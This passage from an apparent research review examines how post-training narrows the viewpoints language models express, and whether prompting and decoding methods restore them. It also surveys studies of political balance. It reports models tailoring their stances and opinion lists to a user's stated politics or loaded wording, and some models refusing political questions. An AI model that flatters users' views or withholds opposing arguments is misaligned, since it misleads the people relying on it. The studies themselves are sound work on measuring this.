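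The coverage result is harder to dismiss because the missing arguments are ones that a newspaper chose to print, and each model had as many attempts as there were human writers. The older debates might have been in the training data, but Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in six forums that the magazine *Boston Review* published between May 2025 and February 2026, some of them after the models' training data ended. The list prompt recovered 53.8 per cent of the human arguments in these forums.

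Kim and colleagues also tested the automatic evaluators that developers use to score responses. Two reward models trained on human preferences scored essays with a common argument higher than essays with a unique one in 66 to 75 per cent of debates. Unlike the HelpSteer test, this comparison didn't hold quality constant, so the result could come from typicality bias or from a tendency for common arguments to be better. Evaluators that scored the quality of the argument did rate the common ones higher, though by less.

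The study's prompt did not ask for probabilities, so it does not show whether verbalized sampling would have recovered more. Verbalized sampling did only slightly better than lists on jokes and factual questions, which is a reason not to expect a large improvement.

### Persona prompts

A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a particular kind of person. Even if a collapsed model always gives the same answer when prompted as a teacher, it may give a different one when prompted as a police officer, so using several personas can produce varied answers.

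Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, tested this with seven models and 100 open-ended questions that real users had asked chatbots, on topics such as religion, gender politics and economic systems. Twenty personas ranged in detail from a single sentence, such as "You are an elementary school teacher," to a biography of about 150 words. The single sentence gave most of the benefit. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location did not reliably help, and on three of the models it reduced the variety of opinions. Adding more personas produced more new opinions than describing the existing ones in more detail.

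Yao also tried telling the model to consider diverse perspectives, but this had a negligible effect on variety. A neutral follow-up question, such as "What other thoughts do you have on this topic?", is a better option for ordinary users. Two rounds of follow-up questions increased variety on every model, even without personas.

The gains were modest, however. In single replies, the full biographies increased the average distance between opinions by 13.6 per cent. Yao measured the variety of opinions, not their validity, and accepts that implausible or off-topic opinions could score well on the measures.

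#### Do personas speak for real groups?

In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) compared personas' predictions with real answers from five sets of survey data. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the personas from real people's film reviews, shopping histories or answers to other surveys. To predict how a group such as Democrats would answer a question, they had the model give a probability for every option as each of 30 matching personas, then averaged the results.

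These personas rarely did better than a prompt with one demographic fact, such as "You are Male." On the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, the error was 0.169 with no information about the respondent, 0.151 with one fact, 0.163 with personas from shopping histories, and 0.169 with personas from film reviews. The main problem was that the model often assigned personas to the wrong groups. Assigning them correctly improved the results substantially, and personas based on answers to other questions in the same survey worked best, especially for small groups. Personas seem to help when they contain evidence about the people in question rather than invented detail.

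*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) reports more encouraging results with demographic information. It examines questions on which no option has more than 60 per cent support within a country. When asked directly, models put too much weight on one option. Combining several perspectives based on age, gender and religion moved the predictions closer to the real distribution. As with the Pew questions, the models chose from options they were given.

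Varying the prompt also helps when an application needs a separate answer from each persona. Jang and colleagues randomly varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. This cut the error on the Pew questions from 0.46 to 0.36 without additional requests, though the error was still much larger than the 0.22 from a single description. The variation also brought the differences between Democratic and Republican personas closer to those in Pew's data, so the added variety was not just noise.

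A persona's reasons are harder to recover than its position. In another part of their study, Kim and colleagues gave models a human writer's main argument, tone and anonymised biography, and asked for an essay from that writer's perspective. In 16 debates where at least three people had made the same main argument, 41.0 per cent of the human writers' supporting arguments were unique. The average was 18.4 per cent when a model wrote as each of those people in turn, and 9.1 per cent when it was given only the question. The human writers more often used particulars, such as lessons from Hurricane Sandy about flood protection or a company's failure to install software updates, while models tended to use general principles, such as the cost to the public when a company neglects its security.

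## Can decoding methods bring out viewpoints that ordinary sampling misses?

A post-trained model still gives some probability to positions it rarely expresses. Decoding methods are meant to bring out those positions without changing the user's question, either by changing how a program picks tokens or by making each new answer depend on the others. They reliably produce more varied text, but it is much less clear that they produce more viewpoints, because nearly all the experiments use stories, everyday questions or problems with a correct answer.

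### Choosing the next token

A model first computes a raw score, or logit, for every token. Temperature acts on these scores. If u_i is the logit of token i, its probability at temperature T is

p_i = exp(u_i/T) / Σ_j exp(u_j/T)

This is the logit form of the earlier rule, which raised each probability to the power 1/T.

Raising the temperature also makes nonsense more likely. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that text sampled directly from GPT-2's probabilities became incoherent even without a raised temperature. They attribute this to the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens that together receive too much probability. Their remedy, nucleus or top-p sampling, keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities total at least p, then rescales their probabilities.

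Min-p sampling, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Turning Up the Heat*, also changes the set of candidate tokens, but its threshold rises with the model's confidence. A token stays only if its probability is at least p_base × p_max, where p_max is the probability of the most likely token and p_base is a setting.

The table applies each method separately to invented probabilities for the word after "Governments should".

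| Token | Model | Temperature 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | Min-p, p_base = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abolish | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| end | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| keep | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| restrict | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.07 |
| lunch | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the temperature makes "restrict" almost twice as likely, but it increases the probability of "lunch" by an even larger factor. Nucleus sampling removes both words, while min-p, with a threshold of 0.05, removes only "lunch". But if the model gave "abolish" 0.97 and "keep" 0.03, the min-p threshold would be 0.097 and "keep" would be removed. Neither truncation method can make a rare position more common relative to the other candidates, so they help only by making it safer to raise the temperature.

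Researchers disagree about how much safer min-p is. Nguyen and colleagues tested the small model Mistral 7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At a temperature of 1.5, it solved 18.4 per cent with min-p and 0.7 per cent with nucleus sampling. At a temperature of 0.7, it solved about 35 per cent with either. They also reported that human readers preferred min-p for quality and diversity. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalysed those ratings, including the third that the original paper had left out. After they corrected for the number of tests, min-p was significantly better in only one of 12 comparisons. In their own runs on GSM8K, min-p generally did no better than other methods when they tried the same number of settings for each. These results give little reason to expect min-p to recover missing viewpoints.

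### Choosing a set of answers

Beam search keeps several partial answers at once and extends the most probable ones. The finished answers tend to be near copies. Diverse beam search, from Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Diverse Beam Search*, divides the partial answers into groups and penalises each group for resembling the ones before it. It therefore varies the set of whole responses. With one answer per group and the simplest penalty, a group picks the extension with the highest

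log P(answer so far) − λ × (number of earlier groups that chose the same token at this point)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Take the probabilities in the table and λ = 0.8, the top of the range that worked well in their tests. The first group picks "abolish". For the second, "abolish" scores −0.69 − 0.8 = −1.49 and "end" scores −1.39, so it picks "end". The third group returns to "abolish", because "keep" scores only −1.83. The fourth finally picks "keep", since two groups have now used "abolish" and one has used "end".

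Two of the first three groups start with different words, but all three start by favouring abolition. With a larger λ, the search would reach "keep" sooner, though Vijayakumar and colleagues found that excessive values produce ungrammatical text. They tested the method on image captions, translation and questions about images. They also observed that the first few words largely determine how much outputs differ. This matters for contested questions because an answer often commits to a side early.

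### Reversing the sharpening

The model of typicality bias by Zhang and colleagues suggests a more targeted use of temperature. In that model, post-training raises the base model's probabilities to a power γ, so that π* ∝ π_ref^γ exp(r_true/β). Raising the trained probabilities to the power 1/γ gives

(π*)^(1/γ) ∝ π_ref exp(r_true/(γβ))

If all the answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for each and cancels. In the four-position example, γ = 3, so taking the cube roots of the unrounded percentages (about 80.4, 17.4, 2.2 and 0.1) and rescaling them to sum to 100 gives exactly 50, 30, 15 and 5.

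When the answers aren't equally good, tempering also weakens the effect of differences in quality. Suppose the model's one answer that supports keeping the penalty only for terrorism is muddled and self-contradictory, and its quality factor exp(r_true/β) is 1/27 of the others'. Tempering changes that ratio to 1/3.

| Position | Base model | Trained model | Trained model after tempering | Training without typicality bias |
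|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolish it, because courts convict innocent people | 50% | 82.1% | 55.6% | 58.4% |
| Keep it, because some murders deserve death | 30% | 17.7% | 33.3% | 35.1% |
| Keep it for terrorism alone (muddled answer) | 15% | 0.1% | 5.6% | 0.6% |
| Abolish it, because only God may take a life | 5% | 0.1% | 5.6% | 5.8% |

Tempering makes the religious argument almost as common as it would have been after unbiased training, but it also makes the muddled answer more than eight times as common as it should be. Even a developer who knew γ could not avoid this, because tempering applies the same power to both typicality and quality.

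#### Tokens and whole answers

Ordinary decoding applies temperature to one token at a time, not to whole answers as in the calculation above. The results differ because rescaling the probabilities at each step doesn't account for how many ways the answer could continue.

Suppose 80 per cent of answers start with "abolish" and 20 per cent with "keep". The "abolish" answers come in four equally likely wordings and the "keep" answers in one, so each of the five texts has a probability of 0.2. Tempering whole texts changes nothing, because they are already equally likely. Tempering tokens at T = 2 changes the split on the first word to 67 and 33 per cent. If "keep" had the four wordings and "abolish" only one, tempering whole texts at the same temperature would give 50 and 50, while tempering tokens would still give 67 and 33. Sampling exactly from tempered whole texts is impractical because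 it requires weighing every possible text against all the others.

Raising the token temperature can easily change an answer's wording without changing its position. If a model assigns a probability of 0.98 to "abolish" and 0.02 to "keep", a temperature of 1.5 raises "keep" only to 0.07. An answer with 20 places where either of two words would do has more than a million possible wordings, so users would hardly ever see the same text twice, but 93 in 100 would still read a case for abolition.

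Raising the temperature enough to change the position more often also makes unsuitable tokens more likely in the rest of the answer. If these tokens have a combined probability of 1 per cent at each step, a 200-token answer has only a 13 per cent chance of avoiding them all.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, also note that raising the temperature mostly changes phrasing. But it can also add content, though this lowers quality. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *G2*, counted how many of ten answers to a prompt were distinct, treating answers with the same meaning as one. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increased the count from 4.0 to 5.5 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

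### Steering with a second signal

More elaborate decoding methods compare the model's next-token scores with scores from another prompt or another model, or measure how similar the answers are becoming. They can therefore steer the output in a particular direction, whereas raising the temperature only flattens the next-token distribution.

#### G2

G2 generates answers one after another and steers each away from those already written. It works as follows:

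1. The model produces its first answer by always taking the most likely token.
2. For each later answer, the program picks a few earlier answers that differ most from one another.
3. At every token, it runs the same model under three prompts. One contains only the user's request. The diversity guide's prompt adds the selected answers and asks for something new. The dedupe guide's prompt adds them and asks for a repetition.
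4. If the model is uncertain about the next token, the program combines the three sets of logits as z + θ(z⁺ − z⁻), where z comes from the plain request, z⁺ from the diversity guide and z⁻ from the dedupe guide. Otherwise it uses z alone.

Suppose the first answer favoured abolition, and the model is about to start the second. Under the plain request, it gives "abolish" a probability of 0.80 and "keep" 0.20. The diversity guide gives them 0.30 and 0.70, and the dedupe guide gives them 0.95 and 0.05. With θ = 0.3, the probability of "keep" rises from 0.20 to 0.44.

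G2 measures uncertainty as entropy, −Σ p log p, and intervenes only when it is above 0.1. It would intervene for probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, which have an entropy of 0.50, but not for 0.99 and 0.01, which have an entropy of 0.06. This protects tokens that are almost certainly right, such as the second half of a name. But it would also leave an almost certain "abolish" unchanged, and that is where intervention is most needed to bring out a missing viewpoint.

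Ruan and colleagues tested G2 on NoveltyBench, a benchmark of prompts with many acceptable answers. An automatic reward model scored quality.

| Method, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Distinct answers out of ten | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 4.02 | 7.97 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 5.50 | 7.24 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95, temperature 1.5 | 5.17 | 7.61 |
| Min-p, p_base = 0.01, temperature 1.5 | 5.25 | 7.61 |
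| Prompt that shows earlier answers and asks for a new one | 6.58 | 4.73 |
| G2, θ = 0.15 | 5.29 | 7.97 |
| G2, θ = 0.3 | 5.80 | 7.79 |

At the weaker setting, G2 added more than one distinct answer with no measured loss of quality. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, however, the same setting raised the number of distinct answers from 3.60 to 5.46 and lowered quality from 7.50 to 7.21. On AlpacaEval, which tests instruction following, G2 cut Llama's win rate from 32.0 to 29.2 per cent. Generation took 1.2 to 1.3 times as long when the three prompts ran side by side, and about 2.6 times as long when they ran one after another.

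Prompting alone gave the most distinct answers but a very large drop in quality. The drop may partly reflect the judge, since reward models preferred common arguments to unique ones in the newspaper-debate study by Kim and colleagues. It is also specific to small models that saw their earlier answers in turn, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if a frontier model were asked for a list.

Both models tested were small. On the same benchmark, GPT-4o gave 1.95 distinct answers out of ten and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.50, so larger models have more to gain. But they may be more confident at each token, in which case G2 would intervene less often.

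#### Bringing back the base model

Conformative decoding uses the base model as its second signal. At each token, the method from Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, first applies nucleus sampling to the post-trained model, then scores the surviving tokens by

w log p_trained + (1 − w) log p_base

and rescales. Their experiments set the weight w to 0.5. They remark that a higher weight would add diversity, but by their own formula it would do the opposite, because it favours the post-trained model.

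If mixing is applied to whole answers, a weight of 0.5 would undo half of the sharpening. The power γ = 3 becomes 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, and the death penalty shares become about 68, 25, 6 and 1 per cent. If it is applied to tokens, the nucleus step limits the effect. Suppose the post-trained model gives "abolish" 0.80, "keep" 0.17 and "restrict" 0.03, and the base model gives them 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. With p = 0.95, the nucleus step removes "restrict". Mixing then raises "keep" to 0.26, but "restrict" stays at zero, whatever probability the base model gives it. Peeperkorn and colleagues tried mixing before truncation, which increased diversity more but often produced poor text.

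Peeperkorn and colleagues tested conformative decoding on stories, using five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 53 writing prompts. Each model wrote 50 stories per prompt, continuing from the opening words of human-written stories. Compared with nucleus sampling, conformative decoding increased diversity within each prompt for four of the five models, while a measure of how closely the stories resembled human ones held steady or improved slightly. Llama 3.1 8B showed no such increase in diversity, and its wording became less varied. The researchers call the improvements "significant but modest".

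Wang and colleagues' method, BACo, switches between the two models instead of blending them. In its best version, the post-trained model supplies punctuation and formatting. Elsewhere, the base model chooses the next token if the probability of its top choice falls below a set threshold. Otherwise, the post-trained model chooses. Because the base model chooses some tokens on its own, BACo can produce tokens that conformative decoding excludes. The base model also contributes most at the start of an answer, where a position often takes shape.

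BACo tries to bridge a wide gap between base and post-trained models. In a preliminary test on real chatbot requests, the base version of Llama-3-8B gave 8.13 distinct answers out of ten with a quality score of 1.28, and the post-trained version gave 2.58 with a score of 7.62. Four expert raters judged BACo's set of answers more diverse in content than the post-trained model's for 77 per cent of NoveltyBench prompts and 58 per cent of chatbot requests, and also rated its quality higher. Agreement between raters on diversity was only fair (Fleiss' kappa 0.27, where 1 is perfect), so the size of the advantage is uncertain. When Wang and colleagues tuned BACo towards more diversity, answers more often stopped too early.

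#### Steering by meaning

Semantic-guided diverse decoding, or SemDiD, comes from Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model*. It tries to separate answers by meaning while the model is still writing them. An embedding model turns each partial answer into a vector, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. One group of answers always takes the likeliest token, and each other group gets a random direction at right angles to the rest. SemDiD then looks several tokens ahead and scores each possible continuation on two things:

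- Diversity starts as movement in the group's assigned direction. Over the first ten steps it shifts to distance from the nearest other group.
- Quality is the model's own probability for the text, with a correction because later tokens tend to have higher probabilities.

SemDiD rejects continuations whose quality Q falls below a floor and ranks the rest by 2Q′D/(Q′ + D), where Q′ is the amount by which Q exceeds the floor and D is diversity. This keeps a continuation from ranking high on diversity alone. For example, one with a Q′ of 0.1 and a D of 0.9 gets 0.18, while one with 0.5 on both gets 0.50.

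Shi and colleagues compared SemDiD with temperature sampling, diverse beam search and two other methods on reasoning, question answering and translation. They measured how often at least one of a set of answers was correct. With the small model Qwen-2.5-3B and 25 answers, SemDiD raised this rate by 1.4 to 5.2 per cent, depending on the task. When another model picked the best answer, the gains were modest. SemDiD took about three times the computation of ordinary group beam search, but only 25 to 35 per cent more time.

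A random direction in the vector space may lead to a more formal tone or a longer introduction rather than a different position on the death penalty. In one example, Shi and colleagues sorted 100 answers to a mathematics problem into ten groups by meaning, and nine of the groups contained a correct answer. The groups apparently differed more in method than in solution. Ten groups of answers on the death penalty might similarly all argue for abolition, each in a different way.

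### Diversity without a trade-off?

Sato's *Improving the Diversity of LLM Outputs without a Trade-off*, published in September 2026, builds on arithmetic sampling. Sampling can be pictured as spinning an arrow on a circle divided into arcs, one per token, each as wide as the token's probability. Ordinary sampling spins a separate arrow for every answer, so all the arrows may land on the same token, such as "abolish". Arithmetic sampling spins once and spaces the arrows evenly. This keeps them from crowding together without changing any single answer's probabilities, because each arrow is still equally likely to land anywhere on the circle.

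Sato adds a step that rearranges the arcs so that tokens with similar meanings sit side by side. In the usual order, "Christmas" and "christmas" can sit on opposite sides of the circle, so two arrows may pick the same word in different spellings. The new step takes a few minutes per model and adds almost no time to each answer.

The claim of no trade-off is correct in that the average quality of an answer can't fall if the probabilities stay the same. For the same reason, a position can't appear more often on average. Suppose that five people ask and, generously to even spacing, that each of the four positions fills one unbroken arc sized by its share under the trained model. The chance that at least one person sees the retribution argument (17.4 per cent) then rises from just over 60 per cent to 87 per cent. For the terrorism position (2.2 per cent), it rises only from about 10 to 11 per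 cent, and for the religious argument it stays at about 0.4 per cent. Even spacing stops a common position from using up every answer, but it barely raises the chance of seeing a position that post-training has made rare.

Sato also proves that an answer is certain to appear once the number of samples reaches 1 divided by its probability. For the religious argument, that would be about 1,200 samples.

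The measured gains are small too. Sato used ProtoQA, a benchmark of everyday questions, such as what people do before leaving for work, that scores each answer by how many people gave it. With three answers from models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, evenly spaced sampling raised the score by about 2 to 4 percentage points over independent sampling. Rearranging the tokens added at most another 0.33 points.

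### Evidence on contested questions

None of these studies reports a separate result for contested political or moral questions. NoveltyBench comes closest because it includes requests for opinions, but Ruan et al. and Wang et al. combine the results for those requests with results for creative writing, random choices and factual questions. A method could therefore score well by naming more holiday destinations while still giving only one view on gun control.

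Neither counting distinct answers nor scoring them with a reward model measures whether they are valid. ProtoQA checks answers against what people said, but its questions aren't about disputed issues. The newspaper debates that Kim and colleagues used to test list prompts would test decoding methods much better, because a researcher could count how many of the human arguments each method recovers.

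The case for using these methods to surface viewpoints is so far indirect. G2 and BACo probably vary an answer's content more than temperature does, and that content includes any position the answer takes. How much they vary the position itself is unknown.

### Combining samples into one answer

To benefit from variety across answers, a reader needs several samples or a single answer built from them.

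These methods also need more access than many commercial interfaces give, so in practice they are for people who run open models themselves. G2 and conformative decoding change the logits at every step, but these interfaces return only text or the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Some versions of BACo choose between models by the type of word and need no logits, but they still need a base model, which these interfaces don't offer. Anyone who can send a request several times can still combine the replies.

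Shi and colleagues describe the first half of such a procedure. They drew 100 answers to each reasoning problem, grouped them by meaning and kept the most probable answer from each group. With 25 groups, at least one kept answer was correct for up to 95 per cent of problems, compared with 92 per cent when they kept the 25 most probable answers overall. A version for contested questions could work like this:

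1. Draw 20 replies in separate conversations.
2. Reduce each to a sentence that gives its position and main reason.
3. Group the sentences by position and reason, ignoring tone and wording.
4. Check any factual claims, and look for evidence that people hold each position.
5. Write one answer that includes every group that passes.

Suppose 15 replies on the death penalty mention wrongful convictions, four argue that some murders deserve death, and one supports keeping the penalty for terrorism. The combined answer might read: "Some people want to abolish the death penalty because courts convict innocent people. Others would keep it because they think some murders deserve death, and some would keep it only for terrorism." It should not add that most people favour abolition, because the 15 replies show how often the model produces that view, not how many people hold it.

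Decoding methods are much more useful when replies are combined, because a position then has to appear in only one of them. The table gives the chance that each position appears at least once in 20 independent replies, first using the trained model's shares and then using the base model's. A perfect decoding method would restore the base model's shares.

| Position | Trained model's shares | Base model's shares |
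|---|---|---|
| Abolish it, because courts convict innocent people | 100% | 100% |
| Keep it, because some murders deserve death | 98% | 100% |
| Keep it for terrorism alone | 36% | 96% |
| Abolish it, because only God may take a life | 2% | 64% |

Twenty ordinary replies would usually miss two of the four positions. With the base model's shares, they would usually miss one at most.

The procedure takes more than 20 times as much compute as a single answer. None of the decoding studies compares it with a list prompt on a contested question, so it is sensible to try the list prompt first, since it takes much less compute. When a post-trained model combines 20 replies into a summary, it may also drop a position that appeared in only one of them, so whoever builds the system should check the final answer against the groups from step 3.

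## How easily is a balanced answer lost?

In June 2026, the Washington Post put 30 political questions to six chatbots and sorted the answers by whether they gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder reports that 80 per cent of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments, and one answer gave only right-leaning arguments. The left-only share was 70 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40 per cent for Grok 4.3. It was 50 per cent even for Arya, which the social network Gab advertises as a model with conservative principles. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 per cent of its answers.

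The Post ran the models with a system prompt that limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level and banned titles and the first person. The prompt did not ask for balance, so the test shows how models answer by default when they have to be brief, not how well they follow a request for several views. A developer may be able to correct a poor default by adding an instruction, but that will not help if models fail to give balanced answers even when asked.

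### A 30-word limit

A later replication ran the Post's questions on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, first with the Post's prompt and then with parts of it removed.

| Condition | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's system prompt | Close to the Post's 80% | 38.0% |
| Same prompt without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
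| No system prompt, fringe questions excluded | 15.8% | 0% |

The word limit caused most of the loss of balance in Claude's answers. For GPT-5.5, the rest of the prompt mattered more, which is surprising because those instructions were about reading level and titles. The replication's author suspects that telling models not to give "the essay" a title made their answers less balanced, because essays usually argue for one side. This is a guess, as the differences between versions of the prompt were within the margin of error.

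The last row uses the same prompt but includes only questions on which at least 30 per cent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30 per cent of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This excludes, for example, the question of whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory. The table's percentages are consistent with 150 answers per model, of which 95 remained after the exclusions. If those counts are right, about two thirds of GPT-5.5's answers to the excluded questions gave only the left-leaning side, as did a quarter of Claude's.

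Those answers aren't necessarily faulty. According to The Decoder, Gemini was the only model in the Post's test to offer an argument for conquest, that it could strengthen the American economy. This counts as balance under the Post's method, but some readers would call it false balance.

A short answer can still give both sides. "Supporters say some murders deserve death. Opponents say courts convict innocent people, and nobody can undo an execution" takes 18 words, and Gemini nearly always gave a similar answer under the same limit. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek instead argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. An operator who asks for short replies, perhaps for a voice assistant, could therefore get one-sided answers without meaning to.

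#### Both sides and a verdict

The Post's method can overstate how balanced models are. A model that always mentioned arguments from both sides but always recommended the left-wing policy would still count as perfectly balanced. For example, the method would count this answer as balanced: "Some murders may deserve death, but governments should abolish the penalty because courts convict innocent people."

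In the replication, two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, therefore rescored the 95 answers from the last row by stricter criteria. By their scores, 72.6 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers showed some leftward preference, but only 21.1 per cent failed to give right-leaning arguments serious consideration, so about half treated both sides seriously and still favoured the left. Of Claude's answers, 29.5 per cent showed some leftward preference, and all of those took the right-leaning arguments seriously.

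When judged more broadly, on framing, evidence and recommendations, 67.4 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers were left of centre, but only 10.5 per cent were solidly left. Claude's answers were even-handed 81.1 per cent of the time.

The judges came from the same two companies as the models they scored, so Hall's objection to self-grading applies. Some of the questions were also slanted. One asked whether the government should decide what colleges teach "or should academic freedom prevail", and a centrist's answer to that could easily look left-leaning.

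### Loaded wording

OpenAI tested the effect of a user's tone in October 2025, with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic had a neutral question, a mildly and a strongly liberal one, and a mildly and a strongly conservative one. On the Mexican border, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the strongly conservative one starts "Our country is being invaded". GPT-5 graded the answers on five measures:

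- **User invalidation:** dismissing the user's view on political grounds, for example by putting their words in scare quotes.
- **User escalation:** repeating and amplifying the user's political stance.
- **Personal political expression:** presenting political opinions as the model's own.
- **Asymmetric coverage:** stressing one perspective where several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for one side.
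- **Political refusals:** declining a political question without a good reason.

Only asymmetric coverage is directly about missing viewpoints, so a poor overall score could have other causes.

OpenAI's models showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and moderate bias on strongly charged ones. Charged liberal prompts had a larger effect than charged conservative ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the worst-case bias scores of the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107. OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than its earlier models. The reference answers that OpenAI prepared as examples of objectivity also scored above zero.

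The company also estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a thousand were political, an overall rate of 0.01 per cent would mean that a tenth of political responses showed signs of bias.

A user can shift an answer without being angry. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about ten contested topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. In one condition, they changed only a politically loaded term in the question, such as using "undocumented migrants" instead of "illegal immigrants". They scored each answer's political stance on a five-point scale.

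The change of term moved the average stance by 0.74 points, towards the side that uses the term. In some cases, it reversed which side the model supported:

| Models | Reversals, multiple choice | Reversals, open text |
|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models | 24.0% | 9.8% |
| Three closed models | 7.3% | 1.2% |

The open-text figures are closer to ordinary use but less certain, because the rate for open-weight models ranged from 7.8 to 20.5 per cent depending on the LLM judge. Not all closed models were steadier than open-weight ones. GPT-6 Luna reversed its position in 20.9 per cent of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9 per cent.

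Building an assumption into the question had a larger effect, averaging 1.14 points. For example, a question about immigration might first mention that it puts pressure on public services, or that it contributes to economic growth. This result is harder to interpret because a model can accept both assumptions without contradicting itself. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that some of the difference may reflect agreement with the assumption rather than a change of position on policy.

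Users also seem to shift models' answers more easily to the left than to the right. The researchers labelled one side "pro", which is also the side liberal users pulled models towards. Averaged over both kinds of wording, phrasing from that side moved answers 0.74 points from the baseline, while opposing phrasing moved them only 0.23 points. This fits OpenAI's finding about charged liberal prompts, although the two studies measured different things.

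### The user's politics

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also kept the wording the same, but gave the models a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice survey question. They wrote 2,700 of these biographies, varying the user's ideology, race, gender, age and education.

The user's stated ideology had by far the largest effect on answers. Answers to self-described liberals and conservatives differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points for the open-weight models in this part of the study, by 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and by 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Race, gender, age and education had small and inconsistent effects, so the models apparently did little to infer a user's politics from demographic details.

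Some models avoided the question instead. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9 per cent of these prompts on the first attempt. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59 per cent, even after retries, and failed more often when the user was conservative, so the researchers left it out of the comparison.

A multiple-choice answer shows a model's stance but not the arguments it would give a reader. A model might tell a liberal that it "somewhat agrees" with stricter gun laws and a conservative that it "somewhat disagrees", and still list the same considerations for both if asked to explain. The biographies were also explicit, so the study doesn't show what happens when a chatbot infers a user's politics from earlier conversations.

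### The language of the question

Nearly all the evidence about balance comes from prompts in English. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, including immigration, gender and climate change. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten with no side specified. The requests for the last group used words such as "about" or "regarding" instead of "supporting" or "opposing". They didn't explicitly ask for balance, so they too tested default behaviour.

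The researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's own arguments for and against, separately for each language and topic. They used it to score every neutral passage from −1 (like the model's case against) to +1 (like its case for), and they call the average score the neutral point. If a model's neutral point on immigration were −0.1 in English and 0.4 in Greek, its supposedly neutral passages in Greek would resemble its own arguments for immigration more than those in English do.

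Amayuelas and colleagues attributed 62 per cent of the systematic variation in the neutral point to language, mostly in combination with topic, 26 per cent to topic alone and 12 per cent to everything involving the choice of model. Switching to another company's chatbot would do little to remove the difference, since the average pattern across ten models predicted the eleventh fairly well (r = 0.61).

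Systematic variation was only 12 per cent of the total, so language explained about 7 per cent of all the variation and the choice of model between 1 and 2 per cent. The other 88 per cent came from differences between passages on the same topic, in the same language and by the same model. These passages differed mainly because each prompt asked for a different genre or aspect of the topic, or used different words. Chance in decoding wasn't the main reason, because the split stayed the same at a temperature of 0. Judging a model's balance from a single prompt is therefore likely to give a misleading result in any language.

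No language leaned consistently to one side. Two languages that differed on one topic could match or swap places on another, so a developer can't correct for a language such as Greek with a single adjustment.

Translation may explain part of the effect, because every model received the same translated phrases. The researchers compared neutral passages whose prompts used different near-synonyms, such as "about" and "concerning". Changing the word moved the neutral point by 0.163 units, changing the language by 0.284 and changing the model by 0.085. To account for the whole effect, a different translation would have to matter considerably more than a synonym. The classifier's scores for individual passages also correlated only weakly with human ratings (about 0.34, against 0.64 between humans), though agreement was better for averages over a topic.

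#### Uneven help for the two sides

Amayuelas and colleagues also adapted Anthropic's paired-prompt test and had Gemini 3 Flash compare 12,318 pairs of passages for and against a position, of which it graded 14.5 per cent as uneven. That figure depends heavily on the judge, since the share of pairs rated even-handed ranged from 86 to 97 per cent across three judges from different developers.

All 11 models did worst on gender, immigration and climate change, where only 60 to 75 per cent of the pairs of passages for and against a position were even-handed. When a pair was uneven, the passage in favour was 11.5 times as likely to be the better one as the passage against. For example, a user who wanted an article supporting environmental policies would tend to get more help than one who wanted an article opposing them. In every language, models also hedged more when arguing against a position.

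### When the user has asked for several views

The failures described so far occur by default. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* tests a harder case, in which the user explicitly asks for variety. The researchers prompted models to list several (for example, ten) possible opinions on a situation in a single reply. They compared the lists with opinions from about 1,200 Reddit discussions, in forums on politics, economics and whether someone had behaved badly.

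When the prompt also revealed what the user believed, the lists covered fewer of the opinions in the discussions, and the models tended to leave out those that opposed the user's belief. A user who wrote "I think executions are wrong. Give me ten opinions people hold about the death penalty" might get ten opinions that leave out some of the arguments for keeping it. This is more worrying than a shift in a model's default stance, because the user has already taken the sensible precaution of asking for a range of opinions.

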